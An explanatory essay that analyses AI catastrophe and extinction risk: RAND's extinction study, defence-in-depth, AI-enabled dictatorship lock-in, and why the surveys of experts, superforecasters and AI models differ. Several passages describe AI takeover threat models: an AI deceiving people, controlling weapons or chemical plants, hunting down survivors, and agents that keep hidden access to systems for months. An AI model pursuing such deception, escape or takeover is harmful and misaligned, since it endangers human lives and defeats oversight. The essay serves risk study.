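Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should affect our opinion of their thesis, because it concerns what happens after a capability exists. This is consistent, but it means benchmark scores alone can't refute the thesis. Better evidence against it would be a run of AI-written papers that expert reviewers accept without knowing who wrote them, followed by new models that arrive faster and faster without a matching increase in staff or computing power. That would suggest self-improvement had begun and wasn't running into the obstacles they expect. Someone who doubts that AI could gain much power should also reconsider if agents broke into a well-defended organisation and kept control for months while its staff tried to remove them, or if AI clearly beat trained teams at political forecasting.

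Someone who expects a catastrophe should worry less if AI did nearly all of a leading company's research for a year or two and progress didn't speed up. They should also worry less if companies ran many millions of highly capable agents and the agents' unauthorised attacks became rarer per agent, stayed small, and ended within hours, including during ordinary work where the agents had no reason to suspect a test.

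Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens is a much poorer test. If the true risk were 1 per cent a year, we would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years safely, compared with 99 per cent if the risk were 0.1 per cent a year. We would therefore learn little about which figure was right from a decade without a catastrophe, and more from near misses and how people dealt with them.

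## Whether a disaster would spread worldwide and last

Most disasters stay in one region, and most end because people notice them and respond. A person can therefore accept that AI might help a terrorist release a virus, or that an escaped AI agent might cut off a country's electricity, and still doubt that the result would be a global catastrophe. The views first divide over whether these limits would hold against something new, and each side has to explain its answer.

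### Three defences

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) argues that to cause extinction, a catastrophe has to start, grow to a global scale, and then reach the last survivors. Humanity can defend itself through prevention at the first stage, response at the second and resilience at the third.

The way a disaster grows determines how much chance people have to respond. A large asteroid does global damage almost at once. In a nuclear war, a decision by a few people releases enormous force in one step, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call leverage. An epidemic cascades through many small steps, and people can interrupt it at any of them. They are less likely to stop it if the disease has a long incubation period or spreads very fast, or if governments don't trust each other enough to cooperate.

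Few disasters could reach everyone, but one might if a poison filled the atmosphere, people carried a virus with them, or somebody deliberately hunted for survivors. A disaster might also kill survivors indirectly, by ruining farmland or destroying an ability that people need in the long run. Which defenses work depends on how the disaster reaches people. An island that closed its ports might escape a terrorist's virus, but that wouldn't protect it from an AI system that had located the islanders and was trying to kill them.

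The chance of extinction from a particular danger is then

Chance it starts × chance it then becomes global × chance it then kills everyone

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century that somebody releases an engineered pathogen, a 10 per cent chance that the resulting outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 10 per cent chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is then 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1%. These three chances are invented, and the third is probably much too high for most pathogens.

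Halving any of the three probabilities halves the overall risk. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing how easily we can halve each one. This usually favours spending on all three defences, because the first improvements to each tend to be the cheapest. Large asteroids are an exception. People can do little to keep the damage local after one hits, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food.

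### When one cause weakens every defence

Studying each defence separately and multiplying the results works only if the defences fail independently. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out interactions between defences. A war between great powers, for example, could weaken several defences at once by stopping governments from sharing intelligence about terrorists, closing vaccine factories, and cutting off supplies to remote communities.

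Suppose there is a one in ten chance of such a war, and that it makes every defence much more likely to fail:

| | No war (90%) | War (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Response fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| Resilience fails | 5% | 55% | 10% |
| All three fail | 0.0125% | 16.6% | 1.7% |

Each defence still fails 10 per cent of the time on average, so an analyst who studied them separately would again calculate a risk of 0.1 per cent. The correct figure is nearly 17 times higher, and about 99 per cent of it comes from the case where there is a war.

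The three-stage formula still works if the probability for each stage assumes that the earlier stages have happened. A war is more likely to be under way if somebody has released a pathogen, so the chance that the outbreak becomes global is 32.5 per cent rather than 10. If it does become global, the chance that it kills everyone is about 52 per cent.

AI could be a common cause of this kind. If power companies, hospitals and emergency services all relied on the same model, a single fault could both start a disaster and disable the response to it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue in their failure-mode analysis of October 2026 that the number of safeguards matters less than what they depend on. They also describe how a failure can escalate, as when a communications breakdown delays repairs, which makes the breakdown worse. They use equations to organise the argument, but they don't measure any real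 network or estimate the probability of extinction.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in many countries on the same day. The failure spread worldwide within hours because so many organisations depended on the same product. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than an hour and a half, and most of the affected organisations recovered within days. The case is a poor guide to a deliberate attack, though, because nobody was trying to keep the computers from working.

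### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could overcome all of these defences. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, explains its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or deliberate warming of the climate, but not whether it would try.

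They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, there would be too few to target everybody or contaminate all the usable farmland. Fires in the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Pathogens were a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand would be enough to revive the species. The team judged that an attacker could probably design a combination of pathogens that was almost 100 per cent lethal. The main obstacle to extinction was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to reach them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports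 that the team couldn't determine whether extinction was likely but couldn't rule it out.

The team didn't think AI could cause extinction by accelerating ordinary climate change, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic the world makes in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" that could falsify their own hypothesis, though they found it unclear how AI would be instrumental.

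Making that much gas secretly would be very hard. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that somebody was releasing CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions from there had risen by only about 7,000 tonnes a year, a rate at which releasing 300 million tonnes would take more than 40,000 years. But the scientists needed several years to find the source, so an attacker who could build factories fast enough, or stop governments from acting on the measurements, might still have time to release the gas.

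RAND concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it;
- control over physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

The last of these is a serious obstacle for current systems. If a pandemic killed most of the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably shut down before it could reach the remaining communities. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that somebody could create a system with all four, perhaps by accident.

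A list of requirements can make an outcome look less likely than it is if readers treat the requirements as independent. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) lists six conditions that must all hold for a self-improving AI to cause a catastrophe: the AI is possible, somebody builds it, containment fails, its developers fail to make its goals safe, it doesn't make them safe itself, and nothing deters it from acting on them. These conditions aren't independent. A developer rushing to beat a rival, for example, might neglect both containment and the system's goals. RAND's conditions may also be linked, since an AI capable of running chemical plants and deceiving their managers might well be capable of maintaining its own hardware. Neither Barrett and Baum nor RAND put probabilities on their conditions.

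### An opponent that adapts

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that raises awareness of extinction risks, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objects that an advanced AI would have no reason to limit itself to three methods chosen by people less intelligent than it is. Unlike a natural hazard, a thinking adversary can change its approach when people survive, for example by searching shelters. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that somebody trying to kill everyone could anticipate survival plans and work around them.

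RAND partly allowed for this. Its pathogen scenario includes follow-up attacks on isolated communities, and it acknowledges that a capable attacker would probably combine methods. A disease wouldn't have to kill 99 per cent of people if the attacker then used nuclear weapons on the places where survivors had gathered. But RAND's most reassuring conclusions are about each method on its own, and it studied only three methods, so it can't rule out others.

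The objection is also weak in that no study of this kind could ever answer it, because somebody could say that a superintelligence would find another way whatever RAND had found. One commenter on the reply complained that it gave no example of a strategy RAND had missed, and argued that even a very intelligent AI would have a limited set of tools. The objection is a good reason not to treat RAND's list as complete, but we can't use it to estimate how likely extinction is.

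The Observatory also argues that an AI wouldn't have to kill many people to take control. In 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction gradually, over centuries, if that were its goal. This would also weaken RAND's point about maintenance, because the AI could keep people alive until robots could replace them.

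The comparison with Rotterdam leaves out that the Dutch surrendered after five days of fighting a much larger army already in their country, and that the occupation ended in 1945 because the Netherlands had allies elsewhere. An AI that controlled only one country would also have to face that country's allies. The argument therefore works best for an AI that already has control nearly everywhere, but how it would gain that control is what most needs explaining.

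The dispute affects what people recommend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the chance of extinction on the present course unacceptably high and recommends that governments build the ability to halt dangerous AI work. Vermeer opposes shutting AI down because people care about its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and AI safety research. The first three would also help against human attackers, but they would do less against an AI that used another method.

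### Killing a tenth of humanity

Extinction is a much higher threshold than the deaths of 10 per cent of humanity, or about 830 million people. Several of the obstacles that RAND found apply only to extinction:

| Obstacle | 830 million deaths | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention has to fail | Yes | Yes |
| The response has to fail | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody has to intend the outcome | No | Yes, in RAND's scenarios |
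| The harm has to reach isolated communities | No | Yes, unless they die out later |
| An AI attacker has to survive the collapse of power supplies | Probably not | Yes, to finish the attack |
| Any survivors have to fail to recover | No | Yes |

A nuclear war could kill billions of people without being an extinction threat by RAND's standard. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that famine after a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion. These estimates depend on how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere, which scientists dispute, and on how well farmers and governments would adapt. Even if the larger war killed only a fifth as many people as estimated, the toll would still exceed the 10 per cent threshold. A false alarm from an AI warning system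 could start such a war and so lead to one of the worst global catastrophes in history.

A pandemic would reach the threshold if it infected half of humanity and killed one in five of those infected. An attacker could cause this without reaching remote islands, but only if health officials failed to contain the disease in most of the world for months. The main obstacle for a cyberattack is still keeping essential services down for long enough.

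RAND's study therefore gives some reason to doubt that AI will cause extinction, but very little reason to doubt that it could contribute to a global catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, similarly concludes that it's unclear how plausible nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage are as causes of extinction, but that their likelihood and scale justify strong efforts to prevent them.

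The threshold also affects which of AI's roles matters most. Enabling an attack or amplifying a war could be enough to kill 10 per cent of humanity. Extinction would probably require someone or something to keep pursuing the survivors, and an AI system acting on its own aims is one of the few candidates. A human group that wanted extinction would need an AI that would continue the pursuit after most of the group had died.

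### Whether survivors would rebuild

A catastrophe that left some people alive could still be existential if they never recovered. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues treat how likely this is as an open question. If survivors usually fail to rebuild, we should spend more on resilience, but if they nearly always succeed, focusing on dangers that could kill everyone directly makes more sense.

A small number of survivors wouldn't by itself prevent a recovery. If 800,000 people survived and the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would reach eight billion in about 930 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, which is closer to the rate before modern medicine, it would take about 9,200 years. Both periods are short compared with the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

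Whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society is harder to judge. They would have books, improved crops and huge amounts of refined metal in abandoned cities, all of which our ancestors lacked, but less coal and oil would be easy to reach. People invented farming independently in several parts of the world, which suggests that survivors would farm again. The industrial revolution happened only once, however, so we can't tell how much it depended on luck.

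The survivors would also have to get through later disasters. According to The Sociable, RAND warned that extinction could remain a high risk even if a viable population survived, because a small, poor society would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. A volcanic eruption that would cause food shortages today might kill most of a population that depended on a few valleys for food.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a failure to recover by a particular date, even a distant one, doesn't show that recovery is impossible.

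### A dictatorship that never ends

A catastrophe could also last without killing many people. A small group might use AI to seize power, or people might gradually lose influence as AI replaced them in the economy and government. Either would be far worse if it led to lock-in.

Insiders overthrow dictators more often than the public does. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who were forced from office between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them (68 per cent) in coups, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

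AI could weaken most of these threats. It could monitor messages and cameras on a scale no human police force could match, and find plotters before they recruited anyone. Automated weapons could replace soldiers, who might mutiny or refuse to fire on a crowd. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

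A ruler would still die eventually. Bryan Caplan argues in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 book that succession has been a major weakness of totalitarian regimes because new leaders may not share the old one's beliefs. Mikhail Gorbachev is an example. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this weakness too. A regime could give AI systems a detailed record of its aims and have them enforce those aims indefinitely, with many copies checking each other for errors.

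A dictatorship that is very hard to remove may still be far from permanent. If a regime has a 5 per cent chance of ending each year, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a century. If AI reduced the yearly chance to 0.1 per cent, the regime would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. Lock-in requires the yearly chance to fall almost to zero and stay there.

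A dictatorship sustained by AI might not last. Other countries could defeat it, outgrow it or show its citizens a better alternative, so a permanent dictatorship would probably have to be global. The few people who controlled the AI could turn on each other. The AI itself might be misaligned and take power from the dictator, though this would be unlikely to free everyone else. Svolik's figures concern leaders, and many coups only replace one dictator with another.

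These objections seem strong for a dictatorship in one country with today's technology. They are weaker for a world government whose AI systems reliably obeyed it, since it would have no foreign rivals and little need for human helpers. Nobody has shown that such a government is likely, but if one formed, history would be a poor guide to how long it would last.

If an AI system rather than a dictator took control, people might disagree about whether the takeover was itself a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that it isn't and that the harm depends on what the AI then does, but they call this assumption contestable and don't endorse it.

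### Evidence on survival, recovery and warnings

Evidence should help resolve some of these disagreements. For example, researchers could find out how many isolated communities could survive without outside help, and for how long. In 1918 American Samoa kept influenza out with a strict quarantine and recorded no deaths from it, while neighbouring Western Samoa let in an infected ship and lost about a fifth of its people. Isolation offers much less protection once a disease gets in. In the remote Alaskan village of Brevig Mission, the same pandemic killed 72 of about 80 adults. Kiribati kept Covid-19 from spreading on its islands until January 2022, when passengers on one flight brought it in.

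A place that can keep out a disease may not survive other disasters. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand global catastrophes, finds that none is resilient to all of them. Australia does well in the widest range of scenarios, but it still depends on trade and international cooperation. Features that help in one disaster can do harm in another. Closing the borders might protect an island from a pandemic but leave it without fuel or spare parts. A survey of isolated communities should therefore record their food, medicine, fuel and ability to make repairs, as well as their distance from everyone else. Extinction by disease would look much less likely if thousands of scattered communities could support themselves for five years than if nearly all of them needed supplies within months.

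To study recovery, researchers could test whether towns can grow food, purify water and restore electricity without imports or working computer networks. They could also study how often past societies regained lost skills after a collapse, and what prevented the others. Past recoveries wouldn't prove that civilisation would recover from a global disaster, because those societies had neighbours who could help or replace them. But if even well-prepared towns failed within a few months, that would be evidence against a quick recovery.

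We might learn the most about AI itself from warning events. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest measuring how often people detect a dangerous behaviour in time, how often they then stop it, and how often they restore essential services afterwards. If people detect 90 per cent of incidents in time and stop 80 per cent of those, they fail to stop 28 per cent of all incidents. Calculating these rates would require companies to report incidents consistently, including false alarms and incidents that did no harm.

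If AI incidents grow gradually, and people catch each kind sooner than the last, we should expect to learn from small disasters before a global one. The July attack on Hugging Face was mixed evidence for this. Defenders ended it within days, but OpenAI had not managed to stop the agents from organising, even after similar misuse in June. It would be more worrying if investigators found that agents had kept access to important systems for months and avoided doing anything noticeable, because we might then have no small disaster to learn from.

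Governments could test for failures with a common cause by running exercises that disable several defences together. A hospital that can cope with losing either its AI systems or outside communications may still fail if it loses both at once.

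## What forecasts say and why they differ

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so nobody can estimate the chance of one from past cases. Researchers instead ask experts and skilled forecasters for their best guesses, and since September 2026 they have also asked AI models. The answers range from about 0.1% to well over 50%. Much, but not all, of that spread arises because researchers ask about different events.

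### One panel, 2 per cent and 62 per cent

The most useful recent figures come from a monthly survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey tracks what computer scientists, economists and technologists believe about AI and compares their views with the general public's (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events in the short term.

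In the panel's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the organisers asked about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave this a 0.3 per cent chance by 2030, 2 per cent by 2050 and 5 per cent by 2100.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports forecasts for a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance, the median superforecaster 70 per cent, and the public 35 per cent.

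The same experts, with the same deadline, gave either 2 or 62 per cent depending on the threshold. The two answers are consistent, because a single crash of an AI-controlled train could kill 50 people. The forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. That ranking may not hold for the larger event, because a software error that kills 50 people is much easier to imagine than one that kills 830 million.

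Read literally, the larger question would count ordinary deaths towards the 10 per cent. About 300 million people, nearly 4 per cent of humanity, die in any five-year period. Most forecasters probably assumed that the catastrophe itself had to kill 10 per cent.

The question also leaves out disasters without mass death, such as a permanent dictatorship. The survey's closest question was about eight large democracies, including the United States, Germany and India. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert saw a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of them will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would be terrible even if nobody died, but far short of a permanent dictatorship.

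### Slow and rapid progress

The organisers asked for the same forecasts under different assumptions about how fast AI advances. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1 per cent in the slow scenario and 5 per cent in the rapid one.

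People who disagree with the experts about how fast AI is moving can still use these conditional forecasts. For example, someone who thought the two worlds equally likely, and ignored everything in between, would get (1% + 5%) ÷ 2 = 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the previous survey, found that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months.

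In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever kill 10 per cent of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting before that happened.

It's harder to say how likely the experts consider each scenario. An earlier survey asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for what had happened, and the organisers reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, points out that these are different things. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 20 per cent for rapid progress, and a reader would take this for a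 20 per cent chance of it. The organisers corrected the wording but maintained that the problem doesn't affect their main findings. It doesn't directly affect the forecasts of catastrophe within each scenario.

### Forecasts made by AI models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a website of forecasts made entirely by AI models. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) explains that AIRO uses the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. On 10 September AIRO's forecast chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of humanity was 0.01 per cent within a year, 0.47 per cent by 2030 and 6 per cent by 2050.

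| Deadline | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no assumption | Experts, rapid progress | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

For the later dates, the models' estimates are slightly above those the experts gave for a scenario of rapid AI progress. This may be because the models' forecasts assume faster progress than the experts expected. The models' forecasts also came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, while the experts answered a month before it.

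The models' estimates for 2050 also differed, with Opus 5 giving 1.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra 7.5 per cent. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports that the website updates as events happen and models change, and that the median for 2050 had fallen below 5 per cent by October. The models' estimate of a catastrophe from any cause was still 8.5 per cent.

The case for taking these forecasts seriously is that in July an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting ability. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that an earlier summary by the institute had made superforecasters sound more confident about AI than they were. A bigger problem is that a benchmark can only score questions that resolve within a reasonable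 time, so a model that predicts near-term events well might have no special insight into 2050.

The four models' forecasts are also less independent than they seem, because two of the models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all four were probably trained on much of the same writing about AI risk. If that writing overstates or understates the risk, taking the median forecast won't correct the error.

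### When a catastrophe counts as AI's

The panel's organisers also calculated what share of all catastrophic risk this century each expert attributed to AI. The median share was about 30 per cent if AI progress is slow and 67 per cent if it's rapid. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause.

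Forecasters who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share disagreed and considered dangers such as nuclear war and natural pandemics substantial risks even without AI.

Forecasts differ partly because forecasters mean different things by an AI catastrophe. Suppose that a nuclear war breaks out in 2060 over a disputed border, and that both armies use AI to assess warnings and choose targets. One forecaster might count this as an AI catastrophe because AI was involved at every stage, while another might say that the war would have happened anyway. They could agree on the probability of the war and still give very different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. The institute leaves the question open by calling the panel's catastrophe both "AI-related"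 and "directly caused by AI", while AIRO's definition requires AI to be the "proximate cause".

Differences in whether experts attribute a catastrophe to AI can explain only part of the variation between forecasts. Without any assumption about progress, the median expert gave a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, compared with 5 per cent for AI. Attributing every catastrophe to AI would therefore only about double the AI figure. By contrast, lowering the threshold from 10 per cent of humanity to 50 people multiplied the panel's figure by 31.

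The shares are also a poor guide to how much safer we would be without AI, because some catastrophes would need both AI and an older danger.

### A conflict that the threshold doesn't explain

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), produced much more alarming figures. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds.

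The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in financial loss. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030. The highest probabilities were 21.5 per cent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 18 per cent for the concentration of power.

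We can compare this with the panel's forecast for its smaller event. If such an event happens at all by 2050, the median expert thought there was a one in four chance that it would happen by 2031. The chance of one by 2031 is therefore about

0.62 × 0.25 = 15.5%

If the 18 risks in the Delphi study were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be

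1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

Both surveys set the damage threshold at $100 billion, but the panel's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times lower. Its event should therefore be more likely, yet the panel's probability estimate was lower than the other survey's.

#### Risks that happen together

Most of the gap comes from assuming independence. In a footnote to the full study behind MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding from the 18 risks that a catastrophe is almost certain. They didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they think the outcomes are probably correlated. The MIT piece, a summary for general readers, lists the risks as its first finding, and someone could easily draw that conclusion from it.

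Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI development goes badly wrong by 2030. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, none of them will. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20 per cent.

The categories also overlap by design. If a company rushed to beat a rival and released a model that helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the resulting disaster could count under competition, dangerous capabilities, weapons and governance failure.

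But the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which is 21.5 per cent in the Delphi study. Even if the catastrophes in that study overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would still be higher than the panel's 15.5 per cent. Complete overlap isn't plausible, because data centres ruining the environment and terrorists releasing a virus have little in common.

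The experts also gave estimates for a world in which governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The highest estimate then falls to about 12 per cent. If the risks overlapped completely, that would also be the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the two surveys would no longer conflict. If the risks were independent, the chance would still be about 80 per cent. The difference between the surveys therefore depends much more on how far the risks overlap than on the assumption of no new measures.

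#### What the experts were asked to imagine

The two questions differ in other ways that could account for much of what remains.

| | Panel, smaller event | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 50 | More than 1 million |
| Damage | At least $100 billion | More than $100 billion |
| Other harms that count | None | Seven other areas, such as privacy and democracy |
| What is counted | One event | Harm from one kind of risk over five years |
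| Summary of the answers | Median | Mean |

In the Delphi study, a total surveillance state or a global collapse of democracy counts as catastrophic even if it causes no deaths or financial loss. An expert who put the chance of catastrophe from the concentration of power at 18 per cent may have been thinking of lost freedom, which the panel's question doesn't cover.

The panel's forecasters also had to imagine one large event, whereas losses in the Delphi study could apparently add up over time. One Delphi expert doubted that modest measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which would total $100 billion over five years without any single disaster. Fraud losses could also reach that amount gradually. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and if AI were responsible for much of such losses worldwide, the losses it caused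 could pass $100 billion in five years.

On the Delphi scale, financial losses reach the threshold for a catastrophe much more easily than deaths do. The scale treats a million deaths and $100 billion as the same level of harm, which works out to $100,000 per death. AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters use 100,000 deaths or $220 billion, which is $2.2 million per death. The thresholds in the panel's question work out to $2 billion per death. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds for different harms might not be equivalent.

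#### How they answered, and who they were

The answer format may also have raised the figures. Someone dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box to be safe, and someone with no idea might put 20 in each. The experts gave all 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with sensible precautions. The list includes exposure to toxic content, and it's hard to see how that could kill a million people or do comparable damage by 2030.

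Forecasts also depend on whether they report the median or the mean. If eight people say 2 per cent and two say 50 per cent, the median is 2 per cent but the mean is 11.6 per cent. The two measures differ most when people disagree sharply, and Saeri and colleagues found sharp disagreement about how likely the worst outcomes were.

The Delphi experts had all worked on AI risk or published research about it. Some had nominated themselves, and they rated only the risks in their own fields. People who spend their careers on a danger may understand it better than anyone else, but they may also have chosen the subject because it worried them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their figures summarise what experts believe rather than how often such events would happen. They call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which would allow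 a tenfold difference.

The panel's estimate of the chance of a particular disaster seems more reliable, because its question is easier to check and its superforecasters, who have a track record, gave a similar answer (0.70 × 0.25 = 17.5%). The Delphi study is better for comparing risks, which was its purpose. Researchers could find out how much the two groups really disagree by asking both the same question about at least one catastrophe, with deaths, financial losses and other harms listed separately.

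Time will help a little in judging which forecasts are right. If the chance of a catastrophe over five years were 85 per cent, spread evenly, the first year would pass without one about 68 per cent of the time. If the chance were 15 per cent, the first year would pass without one about 97 per cent of the time. An uneventful first year would therefore favour the lower forecast, but only by a factor of 1.4. In October 2026 Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) still described the first big AI-enabled tragedy as something in the future, but nobody has added up the slower losses.

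### The earlier disagreements

Experts and superforecasters have given very different answers to the same questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts discussed their forecasts in four stages, according to an account by the institute and Rose Hadshar. The tournament focused particularly on whether participants could persuade each other.

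*How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports that the median expert gave a 12 per cent chance of AI killing at least 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2 per cent. For extinction, the medians were 3 per cent and 0.4 per cent, which the Lancet Commission later drew on.

The experts and superforecasters may have disagreed partly because a larger share of the experts had contact with effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended effective altruist meetings, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. That doesn't show which group was right, since people might have joined the movement because they found its arguments convincing.

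The 2026 panel drew on different people, including many economists, so the difference between the tournament's 12 per cent and the panel's 5 per cent for the same date does not show that experts have become less worried. The tournament also ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people it had chosen because they disagreed. The 11 who were concerned about AI, all experts in the subject, gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. The organisers called this an adversarial collaboration, because the two sides worked together to find questions about the near future whose answers might change their minds.

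The definition explains a little of that gap. It covered extinction and a collapse without recovery, but left out a permanent dystopia because the organisers found no satisfactory way to judge whether one had happened. When they asked instead about more than 60 per cent of humanity dying within five years, the concerned group gave 32 per cent and the sceptics 1 per cent. The concerned group's estimate was then 32 times the sceptics', down from about 170 times, which is still a large difference given that the participants had discussed the subject at length. The organisers chose participants for their disagreement, so neither estimate represents the views of experts in general.

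### Personal estimates

The figures that reach the public are often one person's opinion. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and personally estimated the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) misreported the deadline as 2030, shortening the period from ten years to about four.

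Hubinger and the panel's median expert disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, and their different definitions can't explain the gap. Hubinger gives a chance of more than 10 per cent that everyone dies by 2036. The panel's catastrophe is more than 10 per cent of humanity dying by 2050, which would include that outcome, so Hubinger must think it at least as likely. The median expert gave it 2 per cent, or 5 per cent with rapid progress.

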